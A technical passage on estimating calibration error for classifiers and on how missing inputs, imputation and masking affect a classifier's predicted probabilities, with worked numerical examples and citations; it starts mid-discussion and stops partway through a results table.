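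Another remedy is to estimate the ECE a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on the same records, by repeatedly running the simulation used for consistency bars and computing the ECE each time. An ECE of 0.071 is not alarming if a perfectly calibrated classifier would also get 0.071. Using fewer bins also reduces the false error, but it hides more of the real error.

### How large the bias is in simulations

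Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating bias in calibration error estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They took the outputs of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and, for each network, fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the accuracy at each confidence. They then drew artificial test sets from these curves, so they could calculate the true error and compare it with the estimate. Their figures are for the root-mean-square version of calibration error.

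One simulation used confidences resembling those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and set accuracy equal to confidence everywhere, so the true calibration error was zero. Estimates with 15 equal-width bins were still systematically large across a million simulated test sets of 200 predictions each. In a second set of simulations, a perfectly calibrated classifier could still appear to be off by 2 percentage points with 5,000 predictions.

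The bias was generally largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers and shrank as the true error grew. Roelofs and colleagues therefore expect a measured error of 20% to be fairly close to the true error, while a measured error of 2% could come from a perfectly calibrated classifier. The bias also depended on how the confidences were distributed. With 200 predictions, a measured error of 12% corresponded to a true error of 5% under one distribution and 8% under another.

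They also asked how much data it takes to detect miscalibration if we accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, the error had to exceed 10 points to be detected reliably. A classifier could be 8 points off on the 300 records without a blood test, and the calibration test might well miss it.

The choice of estimator can change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten networks, and in 30% of cases the best method under the standard ECE differed from the best under their own estimator. These networks are old, and their confidences cluster near 1 much more than those of the underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested in 2025. The exact biases probably won't carry over to newer networks, but the bias will still depend on the sample size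 and number of bins.

### Equal-width and equal-count bins

When most confidences are high, equal-width bins put most of the predictions in a few bins and leave little data in the others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence above 0.933, and the other 100 are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.933. With 15 equal-width bins, the top bin holds 900 predictions, and overconfidence in some of them can cancel underconfidence in others. The remaining 100 fall into bins of about 15 each, where sampling error is large.

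Equal-count bins hold about 67 predictions each, and more than 13 of the 15 lie above 0.933. This gives much better resolution where most of the data are. But the lowest bin runs from 0.5 to about 0.79, which is wide enough to hide a lot of miscalibration. If the classifier's confidence drops when a measurement is missing, many of the incomplete inputs will be in that bin.

The evidence favours equal-count bins. They gave less biased estimates in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues. With equal-width bins, the bias on CIFAR-10 grew as the test set got larger, possibly because more predictions landed in sparse lower bins that had been empty. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) found that equal-count bins gave more consistent rankings of recalibration methods.

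*Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) warns that when confidences are extreme, the edges of equal-count bins can lie so close together that they cause numerical problems. As with reliability diagrams, complete and incomplete inputs need the same bins, so the software shouldn't choose the edges separately for each.

The effect of the number of bins depends on the classifier. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), ECE with fixed bins varied by up to 0.02 as the number of bins ranged from 5 to 50, while ECE with equal-count bins stayed stable. The test used synthetic data with an ECE of about 0.43, so a difference of 0.02 was minor. For a classifier with an ECE of 0.02, the same difference would be as large as the ECE itself.

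### Maximum and classwise error

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.05 in the table of 1,000 predictions. It suits applications where one badly wrong range of confidence would be dangerous. It is even more sensitive to small bins than ECE, because a single unlucky bin determines the result. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has 15 bins of 20 predictions each, all at a confidence of 0.8, the maximum error is 0.15 or more about 92% of the time.

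Classwise calibration error is the average of K separate ECEs, one for each class, each calculated from the probabilities the classifier gives that class. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the reported probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the true frequencies were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The ordinary ECE is 0, but the classwise error is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.13.

With many classes, however, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, and so are their gaps. The probabilities for one input sum to 1, so the classwise error can't exceed 2/K for K classes. With 1,000 classes, the worst possible score is 0.002, which would be excellent for ordinary ECE. Averaging over classes also dilutes a large error in any single class.

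Kumar and colleagues use a root-mean-square version called marginal calibration error, which can give more weight to classes whose errors matter more. They abbreviate it to MCE, which other papers use for maximum calibration error.

### Subtracting the bias

Because the size of the sampling error is predictable, we can subtract an estimate of it. Kumar and colleagues take a correction from meteorology for the squared error:

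Σ (n_B / n) · [(conf(B) − acc(B))² − acc(B)(1 − acc(B)) / (n_B − 1)]

The subtracted term estimates the average squared gap that chance alone would produce. For the table of 1,000 predictions, the correction reduces the sum from 0.0020 to 0.0015 and its square root from 0.045 to 0.038.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the corrected estimator needs far fewer predictions to get within 50% of the true squared calibration error. For a classifier with B possible outputs, the number needed is roughly proportional to √B, instead of B for the uncorrected estimator. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates were much closer to the value from the full test set than the uncorrected ones, especially with few predictions or many bins.

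The correction doesn't remove the noise, though. If a bin of 20 predictions has an average confidence of 0.8 and 14 are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.011, so the bin contributes a negative error. The total can also be negative, which means only that there is no sign of miscalibration in the data. For the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues offer a heuristic correction that worked well in their experiments, but no proof supports it.

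No correction of this kind recovers errors that cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the classifier. They fit a recalibration curve, divide its outputs into equal-count bins, and replace each output with its bin's average. The classifier can then output only a limited set of probabilities, so each can have its own bin, and errors at different confidences can't cancel. The resulting probabilities are coarser, which can make the Brier score worse.

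### Letting the data choose the bins

Roelofs and colleagues' monotonic sweep chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then computes the error with the previous number of bins. Like CORP, it assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it treats any fall as a sign that the bins have become too small.

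With equal-count bins, the sweep's bias averaged 0.35 percentage points in size in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, compared with 0.50 for the corrected estimator with 15 bins. But for perfectly calibrated classifiers, four or fewer bins worked best, and the sweep tended to select a poor number. Roelofs and colleagues also note that an estimate that is always positive must be biased when the true error is zero.

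The sweep can fail completely when faulty inputs make accuracy fall as confidence rises. Suppose 500 predictions with confidence 0.6 are right 80% of the time, and 500 with confidence 0.9 are right 70% of the time. The true calibration error is 0.20. Accuracy falls between the first two bins, so the sweep goes back to a single bin and returns an error close to zero. Roelofs and colleagues say they don't necessarily expect accuracy to rise with confidence when the data have shifted.

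Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation. They prove that computing an ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test data. Within each bin the curve is a straight line at 45 degrees, at the height that minimises the squared error, and the ECE is the curve's average distance from the diagonal. The number of bins can therefore be chosen like any other setting of a fitted model, by fitting the curve to part of the test set with different numbers of bins and keeping the number whose curve best predicts the outcomes in the rest.

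If computing ECE involves fitting a curve, we can also fit a better one. Kängsepp and colleagues tried connected line segments and several standard recalibration methods on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They used a million spare images to estimate the true curve very precisely. With test sets of 1,000 images, the fitted curve was on average 0.013 from the true one with 15 equal-count bins, and 0.008 with connected segments.

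For top-label calibration, the most accurate estimate of the total error came from beta calibration, which fits a smooth three-parameter curve. It was off by 0.0044 on average, compared with 0.0051 for the sweep and 0.0064 for cross-validated bins. Isotonic regression was best at ranking six recalibrated versions of a network, but its rank correlation with the true order was only 0.66, where 1 would be perfect. Small differences in ECE between recalibration methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better, even with a good estimator and thousands of test images.

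*V-ECE* (2026), a more recent estimator, also starts from a fitted recalibration curve, but for absolute gaps the curve only has to be on the correct side of the diagonal at each confidence. That is enough because subtracting each confidence from its outcome, reversing the sign wherever the classifier is overconfident, and averaging the results gives the true calibration error in expectation. A mistake about the side matters little where the classifier is nearly calibrated, because the gap there is small. But with 20 predictions for a rare missingness pattern, it may be hard to tell even which side the classifier is on.

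### Measures without bins

Kernel density estimation averages the distance between a kernel-smoothed curve and the diagonal. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one such estimator had much higher bias than any other method, apparently because its bandwidth rule had worked on one artificial example but didn't suit realistic confidences.

Smoothing is more useful for full calibration, where we compare whole vectors of probabilities and the number of possible bins becomes very large. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) finds that kernel density estimators work better than bins here, though they have some of the same limitations.

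Kernel calibration error compares pairs of predictions. In its squared form it is the average, over all pairs of different predictions i and j, of

(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ) · K(p̂ᵢ, p̂ⱼ) · (yⱼ − p̂ⱼ)

where y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight K is large when the two confidences are similar. If the classifier is overconfident near 0.8, both differences tend to be negative there, and their product is positive on average. If it is calibrated, the products average zero, so this estimate has no upward bias. It can also compare whole probability vectors. Its main weakness is that the value isn't an average gap in percentage points and changes with the choice of K, so it is better for testing whether a classifier is calibrated than for describing how far off it is.

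Distance from calibration addresses a flaw in the true calibration error, which can change greatly when the predicted probabilities barely change. Suppose a classifier gives every input a 0.5 probability of being positive, and half of the inputs are positive. The true error is 0. If the output changes to 0.501 for every positive input and 0.499 for every negative one, the true error rises to 0.499, because all the inputs with 0.501 are positive and none of those with 0.499 are. An ordinary ECE would be about 0 if both values fell in the same bin, and 0.499 if a bin edge lay at 0.5.

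The distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the probabilities that would make the classifier perfectly calibrated. Here it is at most 0.001, since moving every output back to 0.5 is enough. Small changes in the outputs can change this distance only slightly, but it is harder to compute than a binned calibration error.

SmoothECE, the measure that Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed, is a practical relative of this distance. At each confidence t it computes a smoothed sum of the differences between outcome and confidence,

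r(t) = (1/n) · Σ K(t, p̂ᵢ) · (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)

and then adds up |r(t)| over the whole range from 0 to 1. Opposite differences cancel if they are much closer together than the bandwidth, which the method sets equal to the error it reports. For the example with 0.499 and 0.501, SmoothECE is about 0.02. It has no bin edges to choose, but it still can't tell chance from miscalibration in a small sample. For 20 calibrated predictions with a confidence of 0.8, its expected value is about 0.07, the same as for a single bin.

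## What probability should a classifier report when part of its input is missing?

When part of an input is missing, there are two different probabilities that a designer might want the classifier to report. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, named both and worked out when they differ:

missingness-unconditional probability = P(Y | X_obs)

missingness-conditional probability = P(Y | X_obs, M)

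The unconditional probability is the frequency of a label Y among everyone who shares the observed values X_obs, whether or not their other values are missing. The conditional probability is its frequency among those who also share the missingness pattern M.

Their example is a model that estimates the risk of severe traumatic brain injury from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say, so a missing answer is evidence of injury. For a patient who can't answer, the unconditional probability is the injury rate among all patients, and the conditional probability is the rate among those who couldn't answer. The two also differ for patients who do answer, because answering is evidence against a brain injury.

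### A numerical case

Suppose half of all patients lack a measurement, and the outcome occurs in 60% of those patients and 20% of the rest. With no other predictor, the unconditional probability for a patient who lacks the measurement is the overall rate, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is 0.2 too low for that group. The error also changes the predicted class from "outcome" to "no outcome". The classifier makes this prediction with a confidence of 0.6, but it is right for only 40% of these patients.

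Patients who have the measurement get the wrong probability too. Suppose the measurement can be high or low, and the outcomes are as follows:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 75 of 250 | 25 of 250 |
| Not measured (values hidden) | 175 of 250 | 125 of 250 |
| All patients | 250 of 500 | 150 of 500 |

The unconditional probabilities for high and low readings come from the bottom row, and the conditional ones from the top row:

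| What the classifier receives | Unconditional | Conditional | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reading | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Low reading | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No reading | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The unconditional probabilities average 0.4 over all patients, which matches the overall outcome rate, but each one is wrong by 0.2. The conditional probabilities are calibrated, here and in general, because each one is the outcome rate among patients with the same observed values and the same gaps. They are also more accurate on average because they use more information. In this example their expected Brier score is 0.39, compared with 0.47 for the unconditional probabilities.

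Catoire and colleagues provide a real case of the same kind, with 678 patients who came to a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-energy accidents, 147 (22%) of whom had severe injuries. Staff had not recorded whether 121 patients needed oxygen, and 48 of those 121 (40%) were severely injured, compared with 18% of the others. With no other predictor, the unconditional probability of 22% would be 18 points too low for the patients without an oxygen record.

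In the Bordeaux data, a missing oxygen reading was a bad sign. It could have been a reassuring one, because, as Catoire and colleagues point out, staff may skip the reading when a patient looks stable.

### When the two probabilities are equal

The two probabilities are equal if the pattern adds nothing about the outcome once we know the observed values:

P(Y | X_obs, M = m) = P(Y | X_obs) for every pattern m that occurs

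This is true when a laboratory assistant drops test tubes at random, and also when younger patients have their blood pressure taken less often, as long as every record includes age and the missing readings have no other link to the outcome.

Missing at random (MAR) is not enough, as Catoire and colleagues prove with a counterexample. Rubin's definition treats the label in a training set like any other observed value, so missingness may depend on it. Suppose staff fail to record a measurement for 75% of patients with the outcome and a third of patients without it, regardless of the measurement's value. The training data are MAR, but if 40% of all patients have the outcome, its rate is 0.6 among patients missing the measurement and 0.2 among the others, as in the example. When the classifier is in use, the label is unknown, so the fact that the measurement is missing is evidence about it.

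The two probabilities can also be equal for complete records but differ for incomplete ones. Suppose a classifier predicts motor failure from a temperature probe that cuts out above 80 °C. If the probe reads 60 °C, knowing that the reading is present adds no information, because the value already shows that the motor is below 80 °C. If the reading is missing, the unconditional probability averages over all temperatures, while the conditional probability averages only over those above 80 °C.

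### What the training data can and can't determine

An analyst can estimate the conditional probability under any missingness mechanism, because each training record contains the observed values, the pattern of missing values and the label. The analyst can collect the records with the same observed values and the same gaps and count the outcomes, without knowing why the values are missing. In the example, the counts are 75 of 250, 25 of 250 and 300 of 500.

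The difficulty is that inputs can be missing in many different patterns. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, show that the best possible predictor may amount to a separate model for each pattern. The models for rare patterns then have very little training data. In Bordeaux, separate models for each pattern had a Brier score of 0.165 (in the halved form), against 0.228 for multiple imputation that ignored the pattern. But for the 15 patients who lacked both the oxygen record and information on clotting disorders, the separate models scored worse, at 0.343 against 0.236.

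Catoire and colleagues take the overall result as a sign that the pattern is informative. This is weak evidence, because the imputation model did worse than the 0.170 it would have scored by reporting the base rate of 21.7% for every patient. Its score probably reflects a poor fit more than the choice of target. The raw counts for the oxygen record are more convincing. Catoire and colleagues didn't investigate calibration.

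The unconditional probability is harder to estimate. For a patient with a high reading, it is the sum of two terms:

P(Y | high) = P(Y, measured | high) + P(Y, not measured | high)

The second term depends on patients whose readings are missing. Suppose the outcome had occurred in 125 of the 250 unmeasured patients with high values and 175 of the 250 with low values, rather than in 175 and 125. The recorded data would be the same, but the unconditional probability would be 0.4 for both readings instead of 0.5 for high and 0.3 for low. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which probabilities are right.

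### Averaging over the missing values

The standard way to compute the unconditional probability for an incomplete input is marginalisation, which averages the predictions for every value the missing part could have:

P(Y | X_obs) = ∫ P(Y | X_obs, X_mis = x) · p(x | X_obs) dx

The first factor is the prediction for the complete input when x replaces the missing value. The second is the probability density of x given the observed values, so more plausible values get more weight. If the missing value is one of a few categories, the integral becomes a sum. In the example, high and low values are equally common, so the result is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. When the integral has no exact solution, a program can draw many values of x at random from that density and average the predictions, which is roughly what multiple imputation does.

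For regression, Josse and colleagues prove that this average is the best possible prediction if the complete-data model is optimal and missingness depends only on inputs that are always observed. Catoire and colleagues give a weaker condition for estimating the unconditional probability. Their condition also allows missingness to depend on the label, as long as it doesn't depend on the missing values once the label and the observed values are known.

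When these conditions fail, the formula is still correct, but the data may not supply the right factors. An analyst who estimates both factors from the 500 measured patients gets 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 for a patient without a reading. This result matches neither of the two probabilities and is 0.4 below the true rate for patients without a reading.

Even a model that fills in missing values perfectly can make wrong predictions if its input doesn't also indicate which values were missing. Josse and colleagues construct a case in which values go missing purely by chance, but the expected outcome for any given value is three times as large when that value is missing.

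Neither target is the probability that the predicted class would stay the same if the missing value arrived, which needs a separate estimate.

### When the mechanism changes after training

The conditional probability depends on the missingness mechanism, the habits and faults that cause values to be missing. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines missingness shift as a change in this mechanism while the joint distribution of the complete inputs and labels stays the same.

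Suppose the hospital in the example starts to measure everyone, and readings are missing only because of random equipment faults. The outcome rates become 0.5 for a high reading, 0.3 for a low one and 0.4 for a missing one. A classifier trained on the old records still reports 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so each probability is wrong by 0.2. The unconditional probabilities, which were all wrong by 0.2 before, are now correct.

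The unconditional probability stays the same under any missingness shift, but it can still be miscalibrated. If the hospital had replaced one informative practice with another, the unconditional probability for an unmeasured patient would still be 0.4, but the outcome rate among those patients could be quite different from 0.4.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a shift in missingness doesn't change the best prediction if the classifier receives the missingness pattern and values go missing either at random or for reasons that depend only on inputs that are always observed. For example, a clinic might start skipping a blood test for more of its young patients. If every record includes age, the outcome rate for 25-year-olds without the test stays the same. An imperfect classifier can still get worse, because a pattern that was rare in training, and therefore poorly learned, may become common.

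If the classifier isn't told which inputs are missing, a change in how often they go missing can badly harm its predictions, even when the gaps are purely random. Zhou and colleagues worked with a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region had been. Many had been vaccinated elsewhere, so their records looked the same as those of unvaccinated people. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the share marked as vaccinated would rise suddenly.

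Zhou and colleagues also give an example that amounts to two sensors measuring the same quantity, with a 0 recorded whenever one fails. If the first sensor nearly always fails during training, a linear model learns to rely on the second. If the second nearly always fails instead after deployment, the model does no better than always guessing the average. In another of their examples, a model trained before such a change can do arbitrarily worse than always guessing the average.

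Catoire and colleagues describe the choice of target as a trade-off between the extra information in the pattern of missing inputs and the risk that the pattern's meaning will change. The conditional probability seems the better default because it is the one calibrated for people who have gaps in their records, as long as the mechanism that causes the gaps is stable. Its users need to keep checking the outcome rate for each common pattern. The unconditional probability makes more sense when the gaps in the training data are unlike those in use, for instance because researchers followed up results that a busy clinic would leave blank. However, it may be impossible to estimate if the gaps depend on the missing values.

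The same concern applies to test data. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) allowed the missingness mechanism to differ between development and validation. They found that commonly used combinations of missing-data methods give biased estimates of how well a clinical model will perform in use.

### Should confidence fall when an input is removed?

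Intuitively, a classifier should be less confident when it has less information. *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule based on this idea for classifiers that combine several modalities, or kinds of input, such as an image and a text. The rule is that removing a modality should never raise the classifier's confidence.

To test this, Ma and colleagues started with a complete input and removed modalities at random, one at a time, until one was left. The violation rate is the share of these removals after which the confidence rises. For CPM-Nets, a method designed for incomplete inputs, it ranged from 3% on a set of bird data to 44% on a set of animal images. For a network that combines colour and depth images, it was about 58%. However, this network can't run with a modality missing, so they replaced the modality with strong noise.

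Within a dataset, some inputs violated the rule when one modality was removed and some when the other was. Giving one modality less weight throughout would therefore not solve the problem. Ma and colleagues instead added a penalty, or regulariser, to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σ max(0, confidence with fewer modalities − confidence with more)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the confidence is 0.70 with both modalities and 0.85 with the image alone, the penalty is 0.15λ. If the confidence with the image alone is 0.60 instead, there is no penalty. Ma and colleagues also tried the plain difference without the max, but this made the confidence for incomplete inputs extremely low.

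The penalty lowered the violation rate in every reported comparison, for example from 39% to 15% for CPM-Nets on a set of face images. It often improved accuracy too, especially when one modality was very noisy. Neither result shows that calibration improved. Ma and colleagues don't report ECE, and the log loss they do report barely changed for CPM-Nets on any of five datasets.

The violation rate uses no labels, so it can't measure calibration. A network that reports a confidence of 0.99 for every input, complete or not, has a violation rate of zero. The rate may still be a useful warning sign, since in the network for colour and depth images its correlation with a separate measure of over-reliance on one modality was above 0.9.

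Ma and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem from information theory that a set of modalities carries at least as much information about the label as any subset of it. The theorem holds for an average over all inputs, but the rule applies to each input separately.

We can see what does follow by considering an ideal classifier, which always reports the true probabilities. Let pₖ be the probability of class k given all the inputs, and qₖ its probability given only the inputs that remain after a random removal. Then qₖ is the average of pₖ over the values the removed input could have had. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The maximum is convex, so

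max qₖ = max E[pₖ | remaining inputs] ≤ E[max pₖ | remaining inputs]

The left side is the confidence after an input is removed, and the right side is the average confidence before it is removed. Ideal confidence therefore can't rise on average when an input is removed at random.

Removing an input can raise the confidence in a single case, though. Suppose a disease is present in half of patients, and two tests are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other given the patient's true state. If the tests disagree, their evidence cancels out and the confidence is 0.5. If we remove one test, the confidence rises to 0.9.

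Both values are calibrated. The tests disagree for 18% of patients, and a single test is right for only half of them. But someone who sees only one result can't tell which patients those are, and that result is right for 90% of all patients. When the tests agree, as they do for the other 82%, the confidence is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. The average confidence with both tests is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.90, the same as with one test, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

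An ideal classifier in this example has a violation rate of 18%, well within the range that Ma and colleagues found for CPM-Nets. To obey their rule, a classifier would have to report at most 0.5 for a single test, at least 0.9 when the tests disagree, or values in between that are wrong in both cases. Some of the violations they measured are surely real faults, but we can't tell how many from the rate alone.

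Even the rule about averages assumes that the fact that an input is missing carries no information. When the hot motor's probe cuts out, the missing reading can justify more confidence in a failure than most readings would. If inputs are removed at random, an analyst can compare the classifier's mean confidence before and after the removal. If it rises by more than chance would explain, the classifier can't be reporting the true probabilities in both conditions.

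## How do imputation and masking change a classifier's calibration?

Averaging a classifier's predictions over every value that a missing input could have requires a model of the missing values and many runs of the classifier. Most software instead fills the gap with one plausible number (imputation) or covers it with a placeholder such as a black square (masking), then runs the classifier once as if the input were complete. This can make a calibrated classifier overconfident, depending largely on whether its training data had the same kind of gaps.

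### Filling a gap with the mean

Suppose that an outcome depends on two measurements through

P(Y = 1) = σ(X₁ + X₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and that X₂ is independent of X₁, with mean 0 and variance 4. A classifier that has learned this formula from complete records is perfectly calibrated on complete records. Now a patient arrives with X₁ = 2 and no value for X₂. The software fills in the mean, 0, and the classifier reports σ(2) = 0.88.

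The predicted probability of σ(2) = 0.88 is too high. Suppose X₂ is either +2 or −2 with equal probability, which gives the right mean and variance. Half of the patients with X₁ = 2 then have a probability of σ(4) = 0.98 and the other half have σ(0) = 0.50, so the outcome occurs in 74% of them. The curve σ flattens as it approaches 1, so raising the logit from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10 to the probability, while lowering it from 2 to 0 subtracts 0.38.

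If X₂ has a normal distribution instead, the average is 0.78. Muller, Scornet and Josse (2026), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, give a formula that for this example becomes

P(Y = 1 | X₁) ≈ σ(X₁ / √(1 + π·s²/8))

where s² is the variance of X₂. With s² = 4, the divisor is 1.60, the logit shrinks from 2 to 1.25, and the probability is 0.78.

The divisor comes from treating the missing measurement as extra noise. The curve σ(t) is very close to Φ(t·√(π/8)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable N falls below t. So the outcome occurs roughly when N < √(π/8)·(X₁ + X₂). If we don't know X₂, we can move it to the other side:

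N − √(π/8)·X₂ < √(π/8)·X₁

The left side is still normal, but its variance has grown from 1 to 1 + π·s²/8. Dividing both sides by the new standard deviation and converting Φ back to σ gives the formula. Muller and colleagues prove that the formula's error is never more than about 0.036 for normally distributed inputs. In this example, the error is about 0.002.

Averaging over X₂ numerically gives these frequencies:

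| X₁ | Reported with X₂ = 0 filled in | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The gap in percentage points is largest in the middle rows, but the last row may be the most dangerous. A confidence of 0.98 implies about 2 errors in 100 predictions, but the classifier makes about 7.

Dividing a logit by 1.60 is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1.60, but complete records need T = 1, so no single temperature suits both. The right divisor for a pattern depends on how much the missing inputs matter to the outcome and how uncertain they remain once we know the observed ones. If X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the software could fill in X₂ with a prediction from X₁. The remaining variance would be 0.76 and the divisor only 1.14. If the gaps are informative, the average logit can also differ between patterns, and a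 temperature can't correct that.

The overconfidence comes from the shape of σ, and other relationships can produce an error in the opposite direction. Josse and colleagues give an example in which the expected outcome is the square of a measurement spread evenly between 0 and 1. Filling in the mean, 1/2, gives a prediction of 1/4, but the true average is 1/3. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues showed in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) that the error depends on half the curvature of the relationship times the remaining variance of the missing input. Here that is ½ × 2 × 1/12 = 1/12, which is the difference between 1/3 and 1/4. Filling in the mean is harmless if the relationship is a straight line or if the observed inputs determine the missing one. A deep network's outputs can curve in either direction, so we can't assume that a mean fill always raises its confidence.

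### Several fills instead of one

Multiple imputation avoids this error by running the classifier on several plausible values of X₂ and averaging the resulting probabilities. Averaging the values first and running the classifier once would give 0.88 again.

Multiple imputation at prediction time needs no retraining. Josse and colleagues point out that if values go missing purely by chance, one can even train the classifier on the complete records alone and use multiple imputation only at prediction time. They recommend this only for very large training sets, since it discards every incomplete record.

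A single random draw isn't enough. At X₁ = 2, the probability computed from one draw has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so it is usually further from 0.78 than the 0.88 from mean filling. Averaging over 10 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.08, and averaging over 100 reduces it to 0.025.

If the training records also have gaps, the imputation model should use the label, Y, to fill them. Suppose X₂ is missing from many training records and the software draws its values without using Y. The drawn values are then related to Y only through X₁, and a classifier trained on them underestimates the effect of X₂. For a new patient, the label is unknown, so the software has to draw X₂ without it.

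### Gaps in the training data as well

A sufficiently flexible classifier trained on records with the same gaps and fills can learn to treat filled records differently. Logistic regression is not flexible enough, because it fits a single slope on X₁ to all records. In the example, the correct slope is 1 for complete records and 1/1.60 = 0.62 for filled ones. The fitted slope falls between these values, so the model is underconfident on complete records and overconfident on filled ones. It can still look calibrated on all records together, because training would have rescaled the logits if that had lowered the overall log loss.

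A common remedy is a mask indicator, an extra input that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. In logistic regression, the indicator adds a constant to the logit of every incomplete record, which Muller and colleagues note is equivalent to learning the fill value during training. The indicator helps when people with missing values have a different outcome rate, but the filled records in the example need a different slope, which a constant can't provide. A neural network can combine the indicator with X₁ and learn both slopes.

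Josse and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible learner with unlimited data reaches the best possible predictor when missing values are filled with a constant. Their proof assumes that only one input can be missing and that whether it is missing depends only on the other inputs. Le Morvan and colleagues extended the result to any number of incomplete inputs, any missingness mechanism and almost any smooth rule for filling the gaps. Their theorem is about regression, but they add that the same argument works for two-class classification, where the best predictor is the missingness-conditional probability, which is calibrated for every pattern of missing inputs.

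The proof requires that a learner can tell filled-in values from measured ones. If the software writes exactly 0 for every missing X₂, a flexible learner can recognise the filled records and give them their own probabilities, because a real measurement with many decimal places is almost never exactly 0. The proof therefore needs continuous inputs. If the missing input is a yes-or-no answer and the software fills in "no", the filled records look the same as records with a real "no", as with the patients vaccinated elsewhere in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

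The theorem guarantees little for a real network, because the function the network would have to learn contains jumps. At X₁ = 2, a patient with a measured X₂ of 0.001 should get 0.88, and a patient with a filled-in 0 should get 0.78. Ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate the jump with a very steep slope, and learning that slope takes many training records close to the line. The theorem doesn't indicate how much data would be enough. Better fills don't avoid the problem. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that if missing values are replaced by their expected values given the observed inputs, and some records are complete, then either the complete-data formula is optimal or no continuous function is. Adding a mask indicator makes the task easier, because the two patients then differ by a whole unit on one input.

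In practice the jumps may matter less than the theorem suggests. Le Morvan and colleagues ran simulations with 50 inputs, half the values removed and 100,000 training records. When they filled the gaps with the exact expected values, a small network came close to the best possible predictor despite the jumps. When values were missing not at random (MNAR), adding the mask markedly improved networks that received ordinary mean fills. NeuMiss, a network layer that learns the fills together with the prediction, was the best practical method in every setting. But these were regression tasks, scored by the share of variance explained, so we can't infer from them whether any of the networks would have been calibrated as classifiers.

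### One model per pattern

Fitting a separate model for each missingness pattern gives each pattern its own slope without filling in missing values. Muller and colleagues prove that this works well for logistic regression if the inputs are normally distributed within each pattern, even when the patterns have different means and variances. The correct probabilities for each pattern then follow a nearly logistic curve that already includes the shrinkage. But when they replaced the normal X₂ in a two-input example with a strongly skewed one, the best logistic curve deviated significantly from the true probabilities.

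If each pattern of missing values has its own model, the models for rare patterns have little training data, but in real datasets values tend to go missing together. In 18 of 20 real datasets that Muller and colleagues examined, the ten most common patterns covered more than 80% of the records. A soybean dataset had only nine of 68 billion possible patterns. But a colic dataset had 186 patterns in 300 records, which leaves hardly any data for fitting a separate model to each.

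### A simulation with known probabilities

With real data, nobody knows each person's true probability, so an analyst can't compare a classifier's outputs with the true probabilities to tell whether it is accurate or only calibrated. Muller and colleagues simulated data to make this comparison possible. Each record had five inputs, each missing with a probability of 25%, and the outcome followed a logistic formula. They trained on between 100 and 50,000 records, tested on 15,000, and repeated the experiment ten times.

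Besides mean imputation and separate models, they tested two more elaborate methods. MICE (multivariate imputation by chained equations) predicts each incomplete input in turn from the others and can draw one set of imputed values or many. SAEM fits a joint model of the inputs and the outcome, then averages its predictions over draws of the missing values. It assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that values are missing at random (MAR).

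The table shows some of the results with 50,000 training records. "Probability error" is the average distance from the true probability. "Extra errors" is the error rate minus that of an ideal classifier. "Miscalibration" is the part of the Brier score that recalibration could remove, minus the ideal classifier's value.

| Method | Probability error, MCAR | Miscalibration, MCAR | Extra errors, MNAR | Probability error, MNAR | Miscalibration, MNAR |
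|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per pattern | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
| SAEM | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.12 | 0.000 |
| Mean fill | 0.08 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.07 | 0.000 |
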